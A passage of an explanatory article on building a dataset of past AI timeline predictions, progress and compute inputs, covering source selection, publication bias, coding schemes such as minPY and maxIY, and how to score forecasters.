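# Compiling a dataset of past AI predictions, AI progress and research inputs, and what it can show

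## What the dataset contains and which questions it can answer

People have published predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, and many of these predictions gave a date. A dataset of past AI predictions combines them with dated measurements of what AI systems could do and of what went into the field, such as computing power, money and researchers. Readers can use it to check how accurate earlier forecasters were, examine why some were wrong, and decide how much weight to give forecasts made today.

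Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, once listed the usual complaints about AI forecasting, including that AI researchers have always been very optimistic and always turned out wrong. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, repeated her list and noted that she did not find the complaints very compelling. A handful of famous misses cannot settle whether researchers have been too optimistic. Answering that requires gathering predictions without picking out the failures, recording what happened, and setting a rule for comparing the two.

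The evidence so far is mixed, and some of it is weaker than it looks. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, of which 15 had already failed. Those failures are weak evidence of over-optimism because human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction that had come due by then had to count as too early, and none could yet count as too late. Predictions with later dates could not yet be judged, a problem statisticians call censoring.

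Questions about the nearer future give a fairer test. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. One question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups were far too pessimistic about AI on this question, but they expected much more from carbon capture and green hydrogen than either delivered. Whether experts are too optimistic therefore depends on which experts, on what subject and how far ahead they are predicting.

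### The three tables

Each row of the first table records a prediction, who made it and when, the date by which it was supposed to come true, and the source. The row should also include any probability or reason the person gave, and their own definition of what they predicted, because "human-level AI" has no agreed meaning. The phrase broadly means machines that match or beat people at most or all tasks, which writers also call artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Small differences in wording can move the predicted dates by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

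The second table holds progress series, mostly scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as an observation that depends on the model, the version of the test, how testers prompted the model, how much computing it could use to answer, the scoring procedure and the date. Each of these should have its own field, because a new version of the test or more computing can change the score even when the model stays the same. The table should also include dated figures for use and revenue, since people forecast those too.

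The third table holds input series. The main one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. For each model, data from the research organisation Epoch AI has fields for the publication date, training compute, estimation method, confidence level and notes on the evidence.

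Money and people are harder to count. AI Impacts' *Possible Empirical Investigations* lists open questions that the group thought might take relatively few resources to resolve, and several concern these inputs. One is the size of the AI field, past and present, with some adjustment for the quality of the work. AI Impacts suggested making that adjustment by looking closely at a few random samples, perhaps with the help of expert opinion. Others are the ratio of spending on hardware to spending on researchers, and the change in the number of mathematicians, scientists and engineers, which could be compared with estimates of how fast their fields advance. Headcount matters when extrapolating a trend because a field that keeps up a steady pace only by doubling its staff every few years may slow down when hiring slows.

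Another item on the list would connect inputs to progress directly by comparing successive versions of software for chess or SAT solving (finding out whether a logical formula can be true) to see how much of the improvement came from faster machines and how much from better programs. AI Impacts also wanted comparison cases from outside AI, such as how long earlier technological projects with a clear long-term goal took to get partway there.

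Dates link the tables. A prediction from March 2022 is matched with the measurements available that month, and its outcome with measurements up to its deadline. Joining progress to inputs also requires the system's name, and public data for this is sparse. Costa assembled 62 systems and found only seven with both a training-compute figure and a time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. (A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 50%.) All 35 systems with downloadable weights had a compute figure and none had a time horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems lacked a compute figure. Costa selected the 62 systems rather than counting all releases, so the fraction means little in itself. But the gaps follow a pattern, and a trend line through those seven points would partly reflect which companies chose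 to disclose their compute, and when.

### One prediction, worked through

Here is an invented example with one row from each table. R is a researcher, S is an AI system, and T is an exam for AI systems.

| Table | Date | What the row holds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 1 March 2022 | R gives a 70% chance that some AI system will score at least 80% on exam T by 31 December 2024. R expects this to take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Best score so far: 45% | Magazine interview |
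| Progress | 12 June 2024 | System S scores 83% on exam T, version 1, with one attempt per question | Developer's report |
| Inputs | 12 June 2024 | Training system S took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, accurate within a factor of 3 | Estimate from chips and training time |

Resolving a question means using a stated rule to decide what happened. The event counts as having happened if the rule accepts any public score on version 1 of the exam up to the deadline, but the same rows would leave the question open if the rule required an independent test. Rules can also fail for unforeseen reasons. A survey about 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models' powers of persuasion. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework that April, and the question ended without an answer, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

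The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. R's one question gives (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Answering 50% to every question gives 0.25.

Whether 0.09 is a good score depends on the baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat. A "no change" rule would have kept the best score at 45% and given R's event no chance, for a Brier score of 1, which is much worse than R's 0.09. Real forecasters often do worse against such baselines. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either "no change" or "the trend continues", partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

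Forecasts are calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events to which R gives a 70% chance should happen. Checking this takes more than one row, and even ten are barely enough. If R is perfectly calibrated and makes ten independent forecasts at 70%, there is about a 92% chance that five to nine of the events will happen. A much worse forecaster could easily get a result in the same range.

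### Four uses

Describing what people believed requires only the prediction table, but the compiler still has to consider who volunteers predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public statements with surveys of roughly similar people and finds that the surveys gave later dates, by something on the order of a decade. AI Impacts had expected a gap like this because people with exciting things to say or a strong agenda are more likely to speak up. The comparison is rough and some of the groups were tiny, but the median of published predictions is still an unreliable guide to what the field as a whole thought.

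Scoring forecasters requires comparing their predictions with a record of outcomes. That record is usually the progress table, but for forecasts of an input, such as the size of the largest training run, it is the input table. Short-term predictions with measurable targets are best suited to scoring.

Finding which assumption failed requires all three tables and the forecaster's reasons. R was right about the exam but expected it to need 10²⁶ FLOP. System S used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 6 × 10²⁵ at the top of the error range, so the result took less compute than R expected. The obvious explanation is better methods, which reduce the compute needed for a fixed level of performance over time. Researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress. Three rows cannot rule out other explanations, such as better training data or old copies of the exam in the training data.

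*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares METR's time horizons on coding tasks with projections by the AI Futures Project, the group behind both the paper and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had originally shared, because that graph contained a plotting error. Someone grading from the graph alone would have looked for a bad assumption in the model.

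The most ambitious use is correcting a current forecast. Muehlhauser (2016), a short study for Open Philanthropy, asked whether patterns in earlier AI predictions should change anyone's views today. If forecasters reliably err in one direction, a reader could adjust a new forecast to compensate. Testing such a correction requires a backtest, which applies it to past data as they stood at the time and measures the error. If the correction uses progress and inputs as well as past predictions, the backtest needs old versions, or vintages, of all three tables, because a forecaster in 2020 could not have used figures that researchers revised in 2023.

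It also requires deciding which past to learn from. A reader who relied on the 15 failures of 2012 would move AI dates later, while one who relied on the mathematics olympiad would move them earlier. The reader can't simply defer to whoever scored best, because in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks.

### How the record came together

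The 2012 study used a collection that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled on commission from the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature and found 257 predictions, including the 95 with timelines. AI Impacts revised the collection in 2015 and kept 65 entries. Because the data were public, Grace could trace one of the study's main findings, that experts predict no differently from non-experts, to a misread spreadsheet column (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, 2016). AI Impacts also wanted the other two tables. Its *Promising research projects* (2018) lists missing estimates and proposes two further projects: collecting past forecasts to see what made some of them succeed, and measuring how much of the yearly improvement in one narrow area of AI comes from hardware.

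Epoch AI has since filled in much of the input table. Its database has 3,731 models, with training-compute figures for 1,429 of them. Resolved forecasts came more slowly. An analyst at Open Philanthropy mentions an early set of 152 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, where predictions beat chance but did worse than the site's average across all subjects. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament, some of them about AI. In 2026 Epoch AI compared 421 people's forecasts for 2025 with the outcomes. The median forecast was close on most of the AI benchmarks, but it put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. All these questions looked only a few years ahead. Sarma and colleagues still count the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration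 among the field's weaknesses. For AGI itself there can be none until it arrives, so checking a forecaster's calibration before then means finding predictions about nearer and narrower things.

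## Finding past predictions and checking the sources

The number of predictions a compiler finds depends on the criteria for inclusion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey of machine-learning researchers, cites an AI Impacts figure of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI as of 2018, of varying quality. The collection behind the 2012 study had 95 predictions with timelines. Before searching, the compiler should therefore write down whose predictions qualify, on what subject, from which years and from which kinds of publication. A compiler who sets these criteria after seeing the predictions can bias the result without noticing.

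Even a harmless-looking rule, such as including only dated predictions, can skew a dataset. Armstrong and Sotala divided predictions into dated timelines and outcomes, scenarios, plans, and general claims about the field, such as arguments that AI is impossible. They could graph only predictions with a timeline. In the data presented in Armstrong's 2012 post *AI timeline predictions*, no prediction made before the 1990s is for more than fifty years ahead, and very long timelines appear only later. Armstrong warned that this was partly an artefact, because early sceptics tended to call AI impossible, which gives no date to plot, while later sceptics were more likely to say "in a century or two". A compiler can keep the early sceptics in the dataset by including undated predictions, marked "never" or "no date given".

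### Four places to look

| Population | Advantage | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Reasons in people's own words, going back to the 1950s | People who volunteer a date are unusual, and compilers search where they already read |
| Surveys | Many people answer the same question at the same time | Organisers choose whom to invite |
| One author's complete output | Misses turn up along with hits | Somebody had to choose the author |
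| Tournament questions | Stated probabilities and a rule for resolution | Only questions that organisers could word precisely and settle |

Surveys are a limited source of past predictions because few old ones exist. The earliest known survey of experts on human-level AI dates from 1972, and the next from 2005. Surveys have also drawn on a narrow group of people. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, 80% of the recorded surveys targeted AI researchers or AGI researchers (people working specifically on general intelligence), and around half targeted AGI researchers in particular.

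Collecting and reading everything an author wrote takes a long time. In 2022 Arb Research, a consultancy, graded predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. According to Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, the project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. Spicer did not automate the collecting, but tried using language models for the next step, extracting predictions from a text. In one newspaper article by Asimov, Arb's readers had found 14 predictions about technology and society. OpenAI's o1 model found 10 of them, and had probably merged some of the other four with similar predictions. It extracted between 12 and 17 predictions depending on the run, while the older GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17. Newer models have replaced both, but a compiler using any model should still record which one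 it was and have a person read a sample of the texts.

Tournament participants answer questions that someone else chose, so they have less opportunity to pick a topic on which they have something startling to say. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that forecasters in the 2022 tournament also had incentives to be accurate and may have spent more time on their answers than earlier forecasters did. But it adds that there is little evidence that superforecasters' skill at short-range political and economic forecasting carries over to AI. Tournaments also leave out anything that nobody turned into a question. One reader of jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*, a blogger's yearly collection of quotations, found it more interesting than the list on the prediction market Manifold, perhaps because it was not limited to predictions that had ended up on a market.

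### How the MIRI dataset was made and edited

The 2012 collection, usually called the MIRI dataset, consists mainly of public statements. According to Armstrong's *AI timeline prediction data*, Wang and Potter gathered the predictions and Kaj Sotala then categorised them. Armstrong also thanks Luke Muehlhauser for helping to commission the work. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single date. He also appears in the data as a non-expert, with a 2007 prediction of AI in 2207 that he no longer stood by.

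AI Impacts later cut the 95 entries to 65. It removed medians of large surveys, each of which had been entered as if it were one person's opinion, along with duplicates from different sources and entries that did not seem to be about general AI. Where one person had made several predictions less than ten years apart, it removed the repeats so that people who talk about AI often would not be counted several times. It also added a few predictions it knew of, so 30 is the net reduction.

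The remaining cuts were for biased collection, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives two examples. One source had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The dataset recorded only the "within 70 years" answers as predictions, so the result depended largely on the question writer's choice of 70 years. The other example is a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The dataset included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's. "Not by 2029" is also a prediction, and a compiler who records only the "by 2029" kind will get early dates from any population.

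The editing left the median of Armstrong's dates at 2030 and moved the mean, which depends heavily on a few extreme values, from 2040 to 2046. AI Impacts did not recheck the 2012 findings on the new version. It kept the deleted entries on a separate sheet, most with an explanation, so anyone who disagrees with a deletion can reverse it.

### Going back to the originals

Much of the dataset came from secondary sources. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the originals of many published predictions and often found that they differed from later accounts.

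The AI pioneer Herbert Simon made one of the most quoted predictions, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the original passage, Simon was discussing which jobs people would still hold. He expected them to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. But the passage can also be read as a prediction of human-level AI, because comparative advantage depends on relative cost, and people can keep jobs that machines are technically able to do. Simon himself distinguished what machines could do "technologically" from what people would do "economically". The dataset row should therefore include the whole passage and a note that its meaning is disputed.

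The date of Simon's prediction also needs checking. Muehlhauser gives 1960. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list, gives 1965 and cites a 1993 history that quotes the sentence. The later date moves Simon's deadline from 1980 to 1985.

A 1970 quotation in *Life* magazine is less reliable. The journalist Brad Darrach reported that Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser could not find. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many direct quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot Shakey, which could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the moon for months with the right equipment.

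Minsky did make an optimistic prediction in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He later recalled believing around 1970 that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. The 1967 text is the better source for Minsky's row, and the *Life* quotation belongs in the dataset only with a flag. Armstrong and Sotala's introduction cites Darrach's article, without a caution, as an example of people claiming that AI was just around the corner.

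The mathematician I. J. Good presents a different difficulty because he kept changing his estimate. In 1959 he guessed that if anyone built a really useful artificial brain within the next century, it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1965 he considered an "ultraintelligent machine" more probable than not within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he put it at about 1994, give or take ten years. Under AI Impacts' ten-year rule, a compiler who starts from 1959 can also keep the 1970 prediction, while one who starts from 1962 has to drop all the others. *Timeline of AI timelines* includes only the 1965 prediction. Keeping every statement, with a field linking those by the same person, preserves the revisions and lets each user decide how to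 count them.

Muehlhauser also looked at who made the 65 forecasts in the edited dataset. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, largely around two mailing lists, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these groups account for 46 forecasts, or 71%. (Muehlhauser counts another 29 as "other", but only 19 remain.) The contractors who searched for predictions were working with MIRI, which one of the 1990s futurists had co-founded and which had created LessWrong, the site that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from another network, such as machine-learning researchers, might have found a fairly different set.

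The collection has only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser counts this as part of the evidence that the AI boom of the 1980s was about narrow commercial software rather than human-level AI. He may be right, but he had come across several forecasts that qualified for the collection and were missing from it, so the gap could be partly due to poor coverage.

### Public statements against surveys

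To compare surveys with public statements, AI Impacts matched seven groups of survey respondents with people in the MIRI dataset. The dates it compared are median predictions of when human-level AI becomes more likely than not.

| Survey | Respondents | Similar people's statements | Survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
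| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts' page on publication biases puts the gap at less than a decade rather than around a decade, and the lower figure looks safer. The largest gap, 23 years, depends on a group with very few members, and AI Impacts gives that group's median since 2000 as 2101 elsewhere in the same analysis. If 2101 is used, the Bainbridge survey's prediction is 16 years earlier than the statements' instead of 23 years later. The other three numerical gaps average about five years.

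Two features of the data probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Kruel's interviews appear on both sides of the comparison, and people do not always state the earliest date they believe in. Someone who expects AI by 2040 but is discussing 2060 may say only that it will exist by 2060, and the dataset then records 2060. On the other hand, matching people by occupation is rough, and some of the gap could come from who happened to be in each group. The survey samples are also odd. According to AI Impacts, Klein's 888 responses came from "friends" of an unspecified kind, and a commenter on *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* points out that Kruel had approached some people because they worked on AGI.

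The 1972 survey is a small independent check on the MIRI dataset. Of the computer scientists who answered, 42% expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years, while all six statements in the dataset from before 1980 put them less than 30 years away. Muehlhauser reports 67 respondents to the survey, and AI Impacts reports 63.

There are good reasons to expect a gap of this kind. Someone who thinks AI is ten years away has more reason to write a book about it than someone who thinks it is a century away, and a publisher has more reason to print it. People also prefer to state opinions they think others don't share, though this should produce very late predictions as well as very early ones. A third effect would remain even if a search found every published prediction. AI Impacts imagines ten authors writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of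 this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so their predictions will enter the dataset, while the others will describe a 2050 without AI and may never give a date.

Surveys weaken these effects because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions, answering takes little effort, and their answers are anonymous. But people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and surveys of AI researchers don't remove this selection. Comparing researchers' statements with their survey answers cannot detect it either, because both come from the same selected group. AI Impacts thinks this selection could shift predicted dates by decades, but cannot rule out that researchers closer to the work know more.

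### Lists that admit only failures

A compiler can also select predictions by how they turned out, which does more damage. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a web page from August 2026, lists 29 people with one prediction each. To qualify, a prediction needed a notable author, a checkable claim and a deadline that had passed unmet by 28 August 2026, so all 29 missed. The headline claim that "12 of 29 named forecasters" missed their deadlines in the last ten years is easy to misread as a failure rate of 41%, but 12 is the number who made their predictions in 2016–2025.

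Calculating an error rate requires counting the successful predictions too. The same list of 29 failures would give an error rate of 50% if people of this sort also made 29 predictions that came true, but 1% if they made 2,871 that came true.

The list is also weak evidence about the direction of errors. Keenable's headline for a version with 23 people is that all but one "aimed too soon". But a claim that AI will do something by a certain year can only fail by being too soon. Someone who expected an achievement in 2040 that arrived in 2025 would appear only if they had also said that it would not happen earlier. The totals also depend on what is counted. When Keenable counted statements instead of people, the list grew to 44 claims by 30 people, including six claims by Elon Musk.

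Keenable labels the list as curated, not a census, and keeps the *Life* quotation on it while noting that Minsky disputed it. A compiler can use such a list for leads, provided they then search for the same people's other predictions, including the correct ones.

Armstrong and Sotala noticed that the 15 failed predictions in their data were similar to the full set in how far ahead they looked, and inferred that recent predictions might well share the old errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that failed predictions are not a fair sample of old predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, with no AI, six of the nine predictions have failed: three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. Short-range predictions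 are overrepresented among the failures, even though the mix of predictions was the same each time. A fair comparison uses all the predictions from each period.

Recording predictions before anyone knows the outcome avoids the problem, and jessicata does this every year. Most of the predictions about 2025 that had come due overestimated AI progress, but jessicata calls the collection a convenience sample and notes that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Publishing early also let the people quoted correct the record. One pointed out that the deadline for their prediction had not yet passed, and another reader found a row with the wrong date.

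### Choosing whose record to check

When a reviewer grades named thinkers, readers can reasonably suspect that the reviewer chose people who would look good or bad. Thinkers' own accounts of their records can also be biased. Luu observes in *Futurist predictions* that futurists often make many predictions and afterwards count only the successes, so someone with 20 hits in 500 attempts can present an impressive list. Collecting all of one person's predictions fixes this for that person, but readers still don't know why the reviewer chose them.

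Researchers often select predictions or forecasters by fame, which is a poor criterion. A follow-up to the 2012 study, announced in MIRI's *New Paper*, examined five famous AI predictions. That selection suits a study of how people argue, but it cannot show how often predictions fail. In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Karnofsky explains that he had Arb study Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because they had thought about similar technologies and were clearly not famous just for having been right. This answers the most obvious objection to studying famous forecasters, but he still picked the three himself.

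Balancing the sample by opinion is no better. *Timelines to transformative AI* started with well-known names, who leaned heavily towards short timelines, so its compiler looked for people such as the economist Robin Hanson to balance them. The resulting sample covers a wider range of views, but its average reflects the compiler's idea of balance.

Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and listed everyone he left out, with the reason. He left some out because he couldn't easily find any predictions by them, at least in English. All the futurists he assessed had poor records, so he added several people from memory to include some accurate forecasters for contrast. He acknowledges that this could introduce bias. The added names may help to show what good forecasting looks like, but comparing their hit rates with the futurists' would be misleading because the two groups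 were selected differently.

A stricter rule is to start from a list made for some other purpose, such as the speakers at an AI conference in a given year. The compiler draws names from it at random, searches for each person's predictions in the same way and for the same length of time, and looks up outcomes only after closing the list of predictions. People with no predictions found stay in the table, marked as such. The speakers may still be more optimistic than the field, but readers know which group was sampled, and the compiler can't choose people by how well their predictions turned out. This method takes a lot of searching and yields few scores. Of the 14 futurists on Luu's Wikipedia list, only three had made enough specific, checkable predictions for him to give them a percentage.

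## Coding predictions so that they can be compared

A prediction such as "within a generation" can't be graphed or averaged until someone decides which years it covers, what event it refers to and how sure the speaker was. Researchers call this coding. Two careful coders can assign dates decades apart to the same sentence, so a dataset should keep the speaker's words and the coder's interpretation in separate fields. Anyone who disagrees with the interpretation can then recode the prediction.

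### What each record should hold

The right-hand column fills in the record for a guess by Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*.

| Field | What to enter | Good's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | The whole passage, uncut | The sentence beginning "My own guess for the time it will take" |
| Date said | Date of speaking and date of printing | Lecture on 17 December 1958, printed 2 June 1959 |
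| Target and definition | The event, in the speaker's terms | A "really useful" artificial brain |
| Date or probability | The claim before any conversion | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ |
| Conditions | Anything the speaker assumed | That it happens within 100 years, which Good thought "odds on" |
| Speaker's field | Occupation at the time | Mathematician and cryptologist |
| Source | Where to find the original | IBM research lecture |
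| Coder's confidence | Separate ratings for date and target | Date high, target medium |

The target gets only a medium rating because Good never defined "really useful". He wrote that a mechanical brain would probably not be useful until it was close to a "critical size", and he expected a good enough machine to design a better one. He probably meant something near or above human level, but the record should mark this as an inference.

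Some predictions need more interpretation before anyone can check them. Armstrong and Sotala wanted to reduce each prediction to a claim about how AI would behave. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 needs no change. Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040 requires a close reading of his paper to find out what would count as one. Armstrong and Sotala also reduced the philosopher John Lucas's argument that AI is impossible to a milder claim, that self-reference will cause problems programmers have to deal with. The milder claim is easier to test and, as they noted, more likely to be true. A coder who often made claims milder for authors they liked would improve those authors' records, so the dataset needs a separate field for the extracted claim, next to the original words.

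A dataset should also record how the speaker reached the prediction, for example by extrapolating a trend or relying on intuition. This should be recorded separately from the speaker's field. The mistaken 2012 finding about experts came from a spreadsheet column that recorded the method, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. Grace found 62 predictions with that label, the same number the 2012 study had counted as coming from experts. The label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Good and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Written definitions of every column and permitted entry would probably have prevented the mistake.

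### Two ways to get a year

Armstrong reduced each timeline to one "median" year for human-level AI. If the prediction was a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If it was a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. For a group of experts, he took the median expert's prediction. If the prediction was only for partial AI or only for superintelligent AI, he used the date without correcting it, since the list had roughly equal numbers of each. He judged phrases such as "within thirty years" case by case, because they can describe a range or an end date.

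AI Impacts coded the same collection with two dates. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year by which the statement implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. The prediction "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. The prediction "AI will not be here by 2080" gives a maxIY of 2080 and no minPY, because the speaker has not said when AI will arrive.

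Either scheme can mislead. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" probably holds a similar view to someone who expects it "within about 100 years", but the midpoint rule can place them 50 years apart because it treats "within" as a range starting today. The two-date scheme avoids this, but a minPY is only an upper limit on the date the speaker had in mind. Someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a minPY of 3000, though they may well expect it this century.

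### Four statements, coded both ways

The years below come from reapplying the published rules, so they may differ from the entries in either dataset. Muehlhauser quotes the three later statements. A generation counts as 30 years.

| Statement | "Median" year | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959: "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1979 or 1980 | 1979 | 1979 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: "within a generation" | 1982 or 1997 | 1997 | None |
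| Good, 1970: "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1994 | 1994 | 1994 |
| John McCarthy, 1977: "five to 500 years" | 2229 | 2477 | 1982 |

Good's 1970 estimate is the easy case, at least for the date. (His target was an "ultraintelligent machine", far beyond any human, which Armstrong's rule treats as if it were human-level AI.)

Minsky's "median" year shifts by 15 years depending on whether a coder reads "within a generation" as a range or an end date. A coder who takes a generation to be 25 years gets 1979 for the range or 1992 for the end date instead. Minsky also wrote that "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, which is a slightly weaker prediction than saying that none would.

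McCarthy, another founder of the field, had just said that progress needed conceptual breakthroughs, and he may have meant that nobody could give a date. The midpoint rule turns his range of 5 to 500 years into 2229. One problem is that the rule averages years, while people who are very unsure tend to think in multiples. Good did so explicitly. Multiplying the ends of his range, 13⅓ and 30 years, and taking the square root gives his central figure of 20. The same calculation for McCarthy gives √(5 × 500) = 50 years, or 2027, two centuries earlier. The two-date scheme at least shows how wide his range was.

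The coding above ignores the assumption in Good's 1959 guess that the brain would arrive within a century. If "odds on" meant 60%, and 20 years was his median given that assumption, his overall probability for 1979 was 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so he thought AI was less likely than not by then. The only date by which he called it more likely than not was 2059. If his guess is coded this way, the maxIY stays at 1979 but the minPY moves from 1979 to 2059, which shifts the middle of the four minPYs from the mid-1990s to 2028.

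In a larger collection, many of these differences average out. The median in AI Impacts' edited dataset is 2030 under Armstrong's scheme, 2037 for minPY and 2033 for maxIY. The mean varies more, from 2046 under Armstrong's scheme to 2067 for both minPY and maxIY, but AI Impacts calls these means "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme dates dominate them. The four-year gap between the minPY and maxIY medians doesn't measure a typical speaker's uncertainty, because the two medians come from partly different people. A "by 2040" statement contributes only a minPY, and a "not by 2040" statement only a maxIY.

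A conclusion that depends on a difference of seven years is therefore unsafe with this data, while one that depends on a difference of half a century is fairly robust to the choice of scheme. The compiler doesn't have to choose a scheme if the record holds the years the speaker named and the word that qualified them ("by", "about", "not before"), because a program can then calculate all three measures, and anyone can add others.

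### Different targets under one name

Definitions can change the result much more than the coding scheme does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey that defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It defined full automation of labour as the point when machines can do the same for every occupation. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 (1,714 answers) and of full automation by 2116 (774 answers).

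This is odd, because an occupation seems to be made of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Yet the gap was over sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The researchers do not know why. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The full-automation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may make people more cautious. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that respondents may have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or may have answered about adoption despite being told to ignore it. Sarma and colleagues misread the question in the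 same way, describing the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

Even if the gap between the HLMI and full-automation forecasts comes from question wording, a dataset should record them separately. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, while the full-automation date moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164. A single merged column would hide the fact that they moved in opposite directions. Merging them is still a reasonable way to summarise the survey. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) does this, partly because the HLMI figure gets far more publicity and a single result makes it harder to pick whichever figure is convenient. With that and some other changes to the method, its 50% year is 2073.

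The same abbreviation can also have different definitions. In a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, HLMI meant that machines collectively outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This is a lower bar than outperforming humans at every task, yet the 50% year was 2060. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work, and reports a median of 2030 among participants in an earlier forecasting survey. The difference between 2030 and 2047 shouldn't be read as simply a change of opinion, because the definitions, respondents and survey dates also differ.

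For narrower milestones, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if a top laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Such a forecast can come true before anyone builds the system, so recording it only as "AI folds laundry" omits part of the claim.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

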